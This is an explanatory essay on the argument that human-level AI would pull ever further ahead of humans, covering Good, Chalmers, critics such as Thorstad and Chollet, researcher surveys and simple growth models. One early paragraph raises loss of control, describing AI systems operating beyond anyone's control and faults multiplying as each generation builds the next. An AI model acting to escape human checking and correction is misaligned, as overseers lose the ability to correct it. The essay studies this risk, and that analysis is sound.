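# The argument that AI, once it reaches human level, will pull ever further ahead of humans

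## The argument set out premise by premise

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work people do by thinking, such as translating a contract or proving a theorem. Since the 1950s a number of mathematicians, philosophers and engineers have argued that a machine as intelligent as a person would soon pass people and then pull further and further ahead. Many writers call the extreme form of this an intelligence explosion, or the singularity. The expected result is superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual tasks.

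The argument starts from the premise that human intelligence came from processes scientists can study. Evolution built the brain, learning fills it, and research adds to what people can do with it. The human level is probably not the limit, so machines more capable than people are possible. If engineers build a machine as capable as a person, it can take over the work of producing better ones. It can do that work faster than people, because computers run quickly and without sleep, and the owner of one good system can make ten thousand copies of it. Each improved machine is better able to make the next. People improve too, but slowly, so the gap between machines and people widens, and it may do so at an increasing speed.

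### Six premises and two conclusions

Six separate claims sit inside that reasoning, and a reader can accept some of them while doubting others.

- Premise 1: Machines reach human-level intelligence. Human-level AI here means a system that matches a capable person across nearly all intellectual tasks. An employer could give it the job of a tax accountant or a structural engineer, and it would do either about as well as a competent holder of the job.
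- Premise 2: Intelligence can keep rising past the human level. Chess is the familiar small case. The best programs are far stronger than any human champion, and the champion's strength turned out to be no limit on theirs. Premise 2 is the same claim about intellectual work as a whole.
- Premise 3: Machines can carry out or simulate the process that raises intelligence, whether evolution, learning or research. For example, an AI system proposes a change to the program that trains AI systems, tries it on a small scale, and keeps the change if the result is better.
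- Premise 4: Machines carry out that process faster than humans do. A learner driver gets a few hours of practice a week. A driving program can practise in a thousand simulated cars at once.
- Premise 5: The gains are not used up by diminishing returns or held back by a bottleneck. Returns diminish when each step costs more than the last, as in a mine that has given up its easy ore. A bottleneck is an input that limits progress however much the other inputs grow: a laboratory that hires a thousand more chemists but still has one furnace will not run a thousand times the experiments.
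- Premise 6: Humans do not speed up enough to match. People use the machines too, and an engineer with AI help might triple her output. According to Premise 6, gains of that kind fall short of what the machines gain.

Two conclusions follow, one stronger than the other.

- Conclusion A: The machines' lead over humans keeps growing.
- Conclusion B: The lead grows at an accelerating rate, which is an intelligence explosion.

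Premises 2, 3 and 4 imply that machines will gain a lead, and whether it lasts depends on Premises 5 and 6. Conclusion B requires a stronger version of Premise 5 than Conclusion A does, since a lead can grow forever at a steady pace. "Lead" can mean either a difference or a ratio. If a machine's score on some test goes from 20 to 40 while a person's goes from 10 to 20, the difference doubles but the ratio stays the same.

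The lead matters to arguments about catastrophic risk because people keep AI systems safe by checking their work and correcting them, and may be unable to do either once the systems are far ahead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, uses "loss of control" for cases in which AI systems operate beyond anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. *When AI builds itself*, an essay from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes one possible route, in which faults that are rare in today's models could multiply as each generation builds the next, while people understand them less and less.

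### Turing and Good

The British mathematician and computing pioneer Alan Turing gave an early version of the argument in a 1951 lecture. He said that once machine thinking had begun, it would soon outstrip human powers, and he pictured machines sharpening their wits by talking to one another. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another talk from 1951, in which Turing allowed that people might keep such machines subservient, for instance "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought that humans should still feel humbled as a species.

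Turing's remark includes Premise 1 as a condition, and Premise 2 is his claim that machines would outstrip us. His mention of machines conversing with each other is a rough version of Premise 3, and "not long" implies something like Premise 4. Premise 5 is absent, because Turing gave no reason to think that the machines' progress would be sustained. He expected people to be busy trying to keep up, but he only assumed that they would fail, which is Premise 6.

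The statistician Irving John Good gave the argument the form that later writers quote. In a 1959 lecture he had already said that people could put a good enough machine to work on designing a better one, and that an explosion would then clearly follow. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, that human intelligence would fall far behind, and that people would never need to invent anything again. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and declined to guess what principles they would use. *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010)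 quotes Good's central passage and restates it as numbered premises.

By this definition, Good's machine is already a superintelligence. He starts beyond Premise 1 and assumes much of Premise 2. He does argue for Premise 3, on the grounds that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity is also better at engineering. Support for Premise 4 is elsewhere in the paper. In the extracts in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, Good supposes that computers will reach a pulse rate about a million times that of the brain. He also thinks that a high pulse rate is not enough by itself, because an ultraintelligent machine would need to do a vast number of things in parallel.

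Good left out Premises 5 and 6. He wrote "unquestionably" instead of arguing for Premise 5. Even if every machine in his sequence could design a better successor, the sequence could still level off, for example if each improvement were half the size of the one before. He also compared these improving machines with humans whose ability stays fixed, and did not say why it should.

### Training, scoring and efficiency

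Premises 3 and 4 concern how AI systems improve, which happens mostly in training. A modern system learns from examples instead of having its knowledge written in rule by rule. Engineers set up a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units whose connections each have a strength, called a weight. When the network gets an example wrong, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers first train a model on billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then refine the model for particular uses.

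Much of the refining is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task and receives a score, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from people who say which answers they prefer, or from a computer if a program can check the answer, as with a sum or a piece of code. Scoring by computer needs a machine environment, which is a setting that a computer can run and score by itself, such as a game, a simulator or a proof checker. This matters for Premise 4 because practice in a machine environment can go as fast as the chips allow, whereas human judges are slow and must be paid.

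Anthropic uses one such environment to test each new Claude model. The model is given code that trains a small AI system and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, without a person judging the results. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The company notes that the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. It does not predict how much a real training run would speed up. The test is still a small example of Premise 3, because an AI system is improving code used to make AI systems.

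To tell whether such work is succeeding, researchers often look at algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. If last year's methods needed 900 chips for a month to reach some test score and this year's need 300, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. A 2024 study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the growth at between twofold and sixfold a year, which compounds to between 8-fold and 216-fold over three years. Developers have also been adding hardware, and the computing power used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. But more hardware requires factories and power stations, whereas an AI system that did good research could raise algorithmic efficiency with the chips it already had. This is why algorithmic efficiency comes up so often in arguments about Premise 5.

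### Intelligence as a range of abilities

So far "intelligence" has meant one quantity that goes up or down. Good relies on this idea, and Chalmers says explicitly that he assumes a single measure for comparing any two systems. But psychologists who test people find many distinct abilities, and a machine can be much better at some of them than at others, to a degree that would be very odd in a person.

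*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapted psychologists' tests of human ability to AI systems. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a common name for human-level AI.) It split intelligence into ten components worth 10 points each, with 100 representing a well-educated adult. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. Both models are old now, but the breakdown is still useful. The mathematics score rose from 4 to the full 10, while the score for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn new things and keep them, stayed at 0.

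*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), proposed a different measure. It lists ten faculties, including attention, reasoning and social cognition, and would score a system on each by the percentage of people it beats in a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A system could then score above 99 percent of people in reasoning and below the median in social cognition. Burnell and colleagues would measure speed separately, since it depends partly on hardware, while Hendrycks and colleagues count it as one of their ten components. Keeping speed separate is better for the present argument, because a speed explosion, meaning runaway growth in how fast machines think, could happen without the machines thinking any better.

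If intelligence is a range of abilities, the machines' lead is a bundle of leads, and some of them may be negative.

### Where Premise 1 stands in December 2026

The argument is conditional on Premise 1. Someone who expects human-level AI to be at least a century away can still accept Premises 2 to 6. Even if human-level AI already exists, each conclusion still requires all five of those premises.

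One fairly direct test of Premise 1 is to give machines jobs that people have already been paid to do. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Each came with a written brief, the input files and the finished work of a human professional. The median project had taken the professional 11.5 hours, and some had taken more than 100. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools that let it act on a computer over many steps, received the brief and the files. Three human evaluators compared its work with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

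In October 2025 the best of the six agents, Manus, scored 2.5 percent. Evaluators found poor quality in 46 percent of the agents' deliverables and missing pieces in 36 percent. Videos came back eight seconds long instead of eight minutes. The table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November 2026, gives that model 41.3 percent, compared with 17.9 percent for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and 20.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

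It is hard to say how close 41.3 percent is to human level. The index is stricter than a comparison with any one person, because each project compares the machine with a specialist. Hardly anyone is an architect, an animator and a sound engineer, so most capable people would probably fail most of the projects. But the index is also lenient, because Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves dealing with a client or belonging to a team. A system could pass all 240 projects and still be worse than people at those things. The index was also not a machine environment when it appeared. Automated graders were not good enough, and a human evaluator needed about 11 minutes for each deliverable, which makes this sort of work much harder to practise on than code that a computer can time.

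Researchers call the abilities of current AI systems "jagged", and the description still applies to the newest models. In a table from Anthropic, Fable 5.2 scores 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, nearly twice Claude Opus 5.5's 21.3 percent. But Opus 5.5 does slightly better on AA-Briefcase, another test of knowledge work, with an Elo rating (a score for relative performance) of 1800 to Fable's 1785. Anthropic also reported in mid-2026 that, in AI research, Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in choosing goals.

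Premise 1 is not yet true if AI is compared with a competent holder of each job, because the best system matches the professional only about two times in five on this sample of work. If the comparison is with one capable adult trying everything, the premise is much closer to true, and the shortfall lies in particular abilities such as setting goals. A rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in thirteen months is reason enough to examine the other premises now, before anyone has settled which comparison is right.

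The unevenness also means that the premises need not come true in order. An AI system does not need every human ability to do AI research; it can be hopeless at floor plans and still write excellent training code. Premise 3 could therefore come true before Premise 1, with machines improving their successors while still worse than most people at plenty of ordinary work. But unevenness can also weaken the argument, because a single missing ability, such as the judgement to pick a problem worth working on, could be the sort of bottleneck that Premise 5 rules out.

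## Philosophical versions of the argument and their critics

Good argued in a few sentences that one clever machine would lead to an intelligence explosion. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument at greater length, numbering the steps so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step they rejected. Several later critics have done so.

### From AI to AI+ to AI++

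Chalmers sorts machines into three grades. *AI* is at least as intelligent as an average human. *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. *AI++*, or superintelligence, is about as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument has one premise for each grade.

- The equivalence premise: there will be AI before long.
- The extension premise: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
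- The amplification premise: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so he claims much less than writers who expect the whole process to take a week. Each premise also holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their existing ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, a shortage of energy, or machines' lack of inclination to build successors. Inability to design anything better does not count as a defeater, because if it did, the argument would claim only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it.

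The equivalence premise is Premise 1. The other two cover Premises 2 and 3, and the amplification premise also contains Premise 5, since the gains have to continue for many generations. Chalmers uses Premise 4 only to justify the words "soon after", arguing that AI+ will run on much faster hardware than the brain. He settles Premise 6 by definition, fixing the human baseline at today's standards and counting people with brain implants as artificial, so humans cannot catch up however much they improve. The economist Robin Hanson objected that people are getting more intelligent anyway, through culture and the Flynn effect, the slow rise in IQ scores. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers answered that three IQ points a decade comes to 90 points in 300 years, far less than the difference between a mouse and a human.

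Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. First, the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to emulate one by simulating its inner workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do it faster. Commentators pointed out that evolution's route may have been very complex, and that anyone able to ask the question must live on a planet where evolution produced intelligence. Chalmers then gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

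### Extendible methods

Chalmers argues that whether machines get past the human level depends on whether they reached it by an extendible method, meaning one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems.

Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible, because getting better at reproduction does not produce more intelligent children. Plain brain emulation has a similar limit. Once the copy of a person's brain is accurate, making it more accurate only makes it more like that person. Machine learning is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the learning. So is simulated evolution, in which programmers breed a population of programs by variation and selection. They can improve the selection procedure or run it for more generations.

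A method that is not extendible could still lead to one that is. Large groups of emulated researchers on fast hardware might discover a better way to build minds, or learn to modify the emulations themselves. Developers build today's leading systems by machine learning, which Chalmers had classed as extendible.

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher among the 26 commentators, objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that the extension premise only requires a method that can be extended a little, enough to get from an average human to slightly past the best one. After that, he expects the more intelligent systems to find new methods. This answers McDermott on the extension premise, but it means the amplification premise needs much more support.

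### The proportionality requirement

In Chalmers's argument, AI₁ is the first AI+ and AI₀ is its designer, probably a team of people. If AI₁ is 10 percent more intelligent than AI₀, Chalmers assumes that it can design a machine at least 10 percent more intelligent than anything AI₀ could have designed. AI₀ was able to design AI₁, so AI₁ can design an AI₂ at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning gives AI₃, and so on. After *n* generations, intelligence is at least 1.1ⁿ times the starting level, so it passes 100 times that level by the 49th generation. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes the same kind of chain and uses "recursive self-improvement" to cover both an AI that improves its own files and one that builds an entirely new system.

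Chalmers assumes that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems, which he calls the proportionality thesis. If the thesis is false, the chain can level off, as it could in Good's argument. For example, if the first gain were 10 percent and each later gain were half the previous one, the machines would never get more than about 21 percent above the starting level.

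The argument also depends heavily on the scale used to measure intelligence. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up represents multiplication by the same factor, a 10 percent gain in every generation becomes a series of equal steps. Chalmers therefore asks for a measure that fits the ordinary sense of "intelligent" well enough for the conclusion to mean what people take it to mean.

His argument also works without a single quantity called intelligence, which helps because the abilities of real AI systems are uneven. It can instead assume that one ability, such as programming, can be used to improve itself, since a better programmer can write a better programming system. It must also assume that a large enough gain in programming always brings some gain in an ability people care about, such as scientific research. If both assumptions hold, research ability will explode along with programming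 ability. The two abilities need not be closely linked, because a superb programming system that was hopeless at biology might still write another system that was good at it.

Chalmers offers Turing as evidence of proportionality. He says that a fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad makes two objections to this example in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). First, it covers a single moment at the very start of computing, when easy discoveries still remained, so it cannot show that proportionality would hold through a long series of improvements. Second, the example blurs the distinction between intelligence and design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer,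 and it is doubtful whether Turing's machines could design anything.

Both complaints are right, and they leave the thesis with hardly any direct evidence. Chalmers came close to conceding this in 2012, when he wrote that the success of his arguments may depend largely on proportionality and that he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it. He also repeated a parody he had heard from a teacher at a discussion in Berkeley. In the parody, a superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher at teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a teaching explosion. Nobody expects one, presumably because a teacher who is 10 percent better does not produce pupils who teach 10 percent better, and because brains can hold only so much. A defender of the original argument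 has to explain why designing AI is different.

Chalmers thought the most likely obstacles were motivational defeaters, meaning that people might decide against building AI+, or AI+ systems might not be inclined to build anything better. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, the consensus was that the American government would not prevent the research, because a foreign power might then build such systems first.

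### Premise 2: room above the human level

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, and doubted only that its intelligence would then run away exponentially. He suggests that intelligence may have a ceiling, just as nothing goes faster than light and brain size seems to limit humans to between 100 and 250 stable relationships. Such a ceiling could be close to human level, but Chalmers replies that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to come close to it so recently. Walsh adds that some problems are beyond any ordinary computer, however fast. As far as anyone knows, people can't solve those problems either, so this limit wouldn't narrow the gap between AI and humans.

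Walsh also asks why the human level should be a tipping point. He argues that Copernicus and Darwin taught us we are less special than we thought, and that intelligence runs along a spectrum from the cockroach through the mouse to us. Advocates answer that humans are the only creatures that can design new intelligence. Walsh thinks this assumes the conclusion, because nobody has shown that people can design a machine good enough to start the process. He is right that the human level is not in itself a tipping point, but Chalmers's argument does not need it to be. For Chalmers, the threshold is the ability to design something better than oneself, and he allows that a machine might reach it while still well below human level overall.

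François Chollet, who created Keras, a tool for building neural networks, made a deeper objection in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He denied that a brain has intelligence by itself, because it works together with a body, an upbringing and a culture. A human brain put in an octopus, he argued, might not survive more than a few days. He also argued that children who grow up in the wild cannot pick up language later, and that people with extraordinary IQs do not take over the world. On this view, most of our intelligence is in our books, tools and institutions, so a better brain would achieve little without better surroundings. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, make a similar distinction between an individual's intelligence and "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for instance with technological artefacts.

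Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" for a machine that starts a chain of self-improvement. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), he answered Chollet passage by passage. He grants that every mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but sees no reason why it must need much. Chollet had also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no method beats random guessing across all possible problems. Yudkowsky answers that the real world is full of regularities, and that some methods pick up more of them than others.

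He illustrates this with ways of predicting a coin. A rule that always gives heads a 73 percent chance is perfect for a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule of succession starts with no knowledge of the bias. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives heads a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), which is about two-thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. Within a couple of hundred tosses it does nearly as well as the fixed rule on the 73 percent coin, and it also works for coins with any other bias. A person can also notice a pattern in the tosses, such as heads, tails, tails repeating. Each method is more general than the one before, and the theorem does not rule out methods more general than a person's.

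As for people with high IQs, Yudkowsky points out that Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's or 10,000 times faster. He argues that we can learn little about what minds can do from the differences among humans, just as we can learn little about whether anyone can build a rocket from the cleverest chimpanzee. His main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and far surpassed human players in three days, which no human who had to reinvent the game alone could have done.

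I think Yudkowsky has the better of the argument about Premise 2.

But Go can be played and scored entirely on a computer, unlike most people's jobs. It is unclear where a machine would get millions of scored attempts at running a hospital. Chollet's point therefore still gives a reason to doubt Premises 4 and 5, since experience of the right kind may be slow to collect.

### Premise 3: improving the improver

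Walsh argues that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it, and he considers this "meta-intelligence" objection one of the strongest. Chalmers writes that soon after machine learning has produced AI, "we will be able to improve the learning algorithm", and Walsh asks why it should be soon. By 2016 large neural networks had become much better at recognising speech and images, but this had not improved the learning algorithms, which people had improved with difficulty. People also find it much easier to learn a new skill than to become better at learning.

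Advocates of the argument draw the same distinction. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Yudkowsky defined recursive self-improvement as improvement in a system's capacity to improve, rather than in its performance on tasks. But the factual half of Walsh's objection is out of date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that AI systems now help write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. Claude's work on speeding up training code is an example. It is still unclear whether an AI that improves training also produces a successor that is better at improving training, which is the question of whether the proportionality thesis holds.

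A more surprising objection comes from mathematical logic. In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Alexander (2019) proves that, on one formal measure, a machine that fully knows its successor's code and truthfulness must be more intelligent than that successor. The measure uses ordinal numbers, which extend counting beyond the whole numbers. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after all the whole numbers and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and, much later, ω² and beyond.

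A computer program can stand for an ordinal. A program that stops without printing anything stands for 0, and a program that prints only that program stands for 1. A program that prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever stands for ω. In general, a program that prints only ordinal programs stands for the smallest ordinal bigger than all those it prints. Reaching each new stage means spotting the pattern so far and going beyond it, which is why Alexander connects ordinals with intelligence. An agent's score is the smallest ordinal bigger than every ordinal whose program it knows to be an ordinal program.

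Suppose that machine A designs machine B, knows B's code, and knows that everything B knows is true. From the code, A can write a program P that prints every program B knows to be an ordinal program. Since A knows that B is truthful, A knows that everything P prints is an ordinal program, and therefore that P is one too. But P stands for an ordinal bigger than any that B knows, so A has the higher score. Because every descending sequence of ordinals ends, there can also be no endless line of machines in which each knows the next one's code and truthfulness. This second result does not depend on accepting the score as a measure of intelligence.

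The proof requires ideal agents who have unlimited time, know every logical consequence of what they know, believe nothing false, and know the basic rule for ordinals. Real designers are not like this. An engineer can know every line of a chess program and still lose to it, because she has no time to work out what the code will do. Designers also usually cannot confirm that a successor is truthful. A developer may have every weight in a neural network and still not know which of its answers will be wrong.

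Alexander points out that designers can also escape the theorem by collaborating. If machines S and T each write part of a new machine U and keep their parts secret from each other, neither knows U's whole code, so the theorem does not apply and U may be more intelligent than both. If they shared their work, each would know all of the code and the theorem would apply. Alexander compares this to the Knight–Darwin law in biology, which says that no line of organisms can reproduce asexually forever.

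### Premise 4: speed without insight

Some advocates rely heavily on the speed of computer chips. Walsh answers, adapting an idea from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Chalmers partly agrees, since he does not count faster hardware as a gain in intelligence. But he thinks speed could do a great deal even if intelligence stopped rising. In 2012 he imagined a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He thought such a being would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs.

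The examples of the physicist and the dog do not conflict, because speed multiplies existing ability, and a physicist has much more of the relevant ability than a dog. Premise 4 therefore matters most once machines are competent researchers. Even then, it applies only to the thinking. The Manhattan Project, for example, also had to build factories.

### Premise 5: whether the gains last

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the growth claimed by the singularity hypothesis, which he defines as the view that the intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and control human destiny. This is a strong form of Conclusion B, and he gives five reasons for doubting it.

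**Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.** Many things grow fast for a while and then stop. A famous model from 1960 projected that the human population would become infinite by 2026, but the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. So advocates have to show that AI will keep improving quickly, not just that it is doing so now. This standard is fair, but how much evidence it requires depends on the claim. By Thorstad's arithmetic, intelligence that doubled every two years would grow a thousandfold in twenty, which would fit Chalmers's "within decades" without any increase in the percentage growth rate.

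**Good ideas become harder to find.** Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first. He cites drug development and computer chips as fields where each advance now requires more research than earlier ones did. He argues that the cause lies in the problems themselves, so giving them to machines will not remove it. The obvious reply is that more and better machines might make discoveries faster than the remaining problems get harder. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the evidence as mixed but finds some indication that the returns to software research could be high enough for runaway growth.

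**Bottlenecks.** If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Mining, construction and power generation are hard to speed up. In the reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky accepted a version of this, guessing that researchers who thought a thousand times faster might speed up progress only fiftyfold. He also argued that intelligent agents find ways round bottlenecks, since otherwise a shortage of wheat in 1200 would have stopped the world economy from growing. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts the issue in economic terms. Sceptics hold that more thinking cannot make up for a lack of computing power for long, because researchers eventually have to test their ideas in large experiments. If they are right, extra machine researchers will end up waiting for chips. Even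 with a tenfold limit, though, machines would do research much faster than people, so the limit counts against Conclusion B but not Conclusion A.

**Physical constraints.** The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times the width of an atom, and chip factories cost billions of dollars. Limits like these will slow growth. Chalmers accepts this and notes that most feedback loops in nature run out of resources. But the limits weaken the argument only if they take effect before AI is far ahead of humans. Yudkowsky makes this point by comparing AI to a supernova, whose heat is finite but still lethal.

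**Intelligence grows more slowly than its inputs.** The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. This is his weakest reason, at least for the games. Elo ratings are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in Elo means exponential growth in those odds. Thorstad can fairly reply that advocates should say which scale they mean and show that a gain on it brings an equal gain in the ability to design AI.

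Thorstad makes a similar case against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who holds that the rate at which AI's intelligence grows equals the design effort going into it divided by the difficulty of improving it. To get an intelligence explosion, Bostrom supposes that difficulty falls as intelligence rises, and appeals to the steady doubling of computer power. Thorstad answers that those doublings took a huge increase in research effort, so difficulty was rising.

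In the working-paper version of *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) called the growth assumptions "implausible". In the published version he calls them "undersupported", which is the better word. His second and third reasons are serious, but how serious depends on quantities that philosophers cannot provide, such as how fast research gets harder and how far clever experiments can make up for a shortage of chips.

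### What AI researchers say

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. About 300 of them considered a version of the argument: if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave this a 41 to 60 percent chance of being broadly correct. The median answer was the same in 2016 and 2022.

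That question is about technology as a whole, so it does not directly measure the machines' lead. A closer measure is respondents' estimate of how likely AI is to be vastly better than humans at some point after machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median estimate was 10 percent for two years after that milestone and 60 percent for thirty years after, so the typical respondent thought a very large lead was more likely than not, but unlikely to come quickly.

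*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that researchers remain divided on the risks and timing of an intelligence explosion, and on whether one is possible. Its organisers chose participants partly for the diversity of their views, so it cannot show how common each position is.

The survey shows that many people who know the technology take the argument seriously, but it is much weaker evidence that the argument is sound. Only 15 percent of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and the answers depended on the wording. Respondents gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but put the date for even odds of machines being able to take over every occupation at 2116, although the two questions are nearly the same. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, while the median verdict on the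 explosion argument had not changed. This may be because researchers learned a lot about Premise 1 from a year of impressive new systems, but very little about Premise 5.

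## Mathematical models of a growing lead and of an explosion

Premise 5 is about whether each improvement in machines makes the next one easier, harder or neither. Economists and computer scientists have modeled this with equations, and even very simple models show that Conclusion A requires much weaker assumptions than Conclusion B.

### One process at two speeds

Suppose that humans and machines both start at level 1 on some scale of intelligence and improve by the same process, but machines run it ten times faster. What happens next depends on the process. Here are four possibilities, with growth compounding continuously.

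| | How machines improve (humans do the same at a tenth of the speed) | Humans after 50 years | Machines after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gains | by 0.2 a year | 2 | 11 |
| Compound growth | by 20 percent a year | 2.7 | about 22,000 |
| Shared ceiling | by 20 percent a year of the distance left to level 10 | 6.7 | 10 |
| Runaway growth | at a percentage rate that rises with the level | infinite at year 50 | infinite at year 5 |

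With steady gains, the difference between machines and humans widens by 0.18 a year indefinitely, so Conclusion A is true if the lead is measured as a difference. The ratio is 5.5 after 50 years and approaches 10 but never passes it.

With compound growth, the difference and the ratio both grow without limit. After 50 years the machines' level is about 8,000 times the humans'. But the growth does not accelerate in the sense that matters for Conclusion B, because the percentage growth rate stays constant, with the machines' level doubling every three and a half years.

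Neither conclusion holds if the machines and humans share a ceiling. The machines are 6.3 levels ahead after about 13 years, but by then they are so close to the ceiling that they can barely improve, and the humans catch up. After 200 years the difference is less than 0.2 levels.

Only runaway growth gives Conclusion B. In this model, the machines' level I follows dI/dt = 0.2 I², with t in years, so they grow at 20 percent a year at level 1 and at 100 percent a year at level 5. Starting from level 1, the solution is I = 1/(1 − 0.2t), which reaches 5 after four years, 10 after four and a half, 50 after 4.9, and infinity after five, when the humans are at 1.1. The same equation at a tenth of the speed gives the humans an explosion 45 years later. The explosion comes from the growth rate rising with the level, and the tenfold speed only changes the date.

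The explosion also need not be quick. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) has a general formula for the time to infinity. If the equation has Iᵖ in place of I², with p greater than 1, the machines' level becomes infinite after 1/(0.2(p − 1)) years. That is five years for p = 2, but 50 years for p = 1.1 and 500 for p = 1.01.

In all these cases the humans work alone, which assumes Premise 6. Suppose instead that they learn from the machines and close 5 percent of the difference every year. With steady gains, the lead levels off at 3.6. With compound growth, the difference still grows forever, but the ratio settles at about 4.6. Conclusion A therefore requires less of Premise 5 than Conclusion B does, but it still requires Premise 6.

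A lead can also be dangerous without an explosion. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord points out that if automation merely made AI research ten times faster, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers make in ten.

### Shorter and shorter design cycles

The growth rate may rise with the level because of speed. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) quotes a 1996 argument by Yudkowsky. Suppose that engineers take two years to double the speed of computers, and that AI systems running on those computers then take over the engineering. The next doubling still takes two years of their thinking time, but only one calendar year because they think twice as fast. The doubling after that takes six months, and the next takes three.

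2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4

After any number of cycles, the time elapsed is four years minus the length of the last cycle, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This is a speed explosion, because the machines think faster and faster but no better. Taken literally, it is physically absurd. The twentieth cycle would last two minutes, and somebody would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips in that time.

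Ord describes how the roboticist Hans Moravec found that the cycles can shrink much more slowly than by half each time and still produce an explosion. If the nth cycle lasts 2/n² years, all the cycles together take about 3.3 years. If it lasts 2/n years, the total grows without limit and there is no explosion, although the first thousand cycles take only about 15 years.

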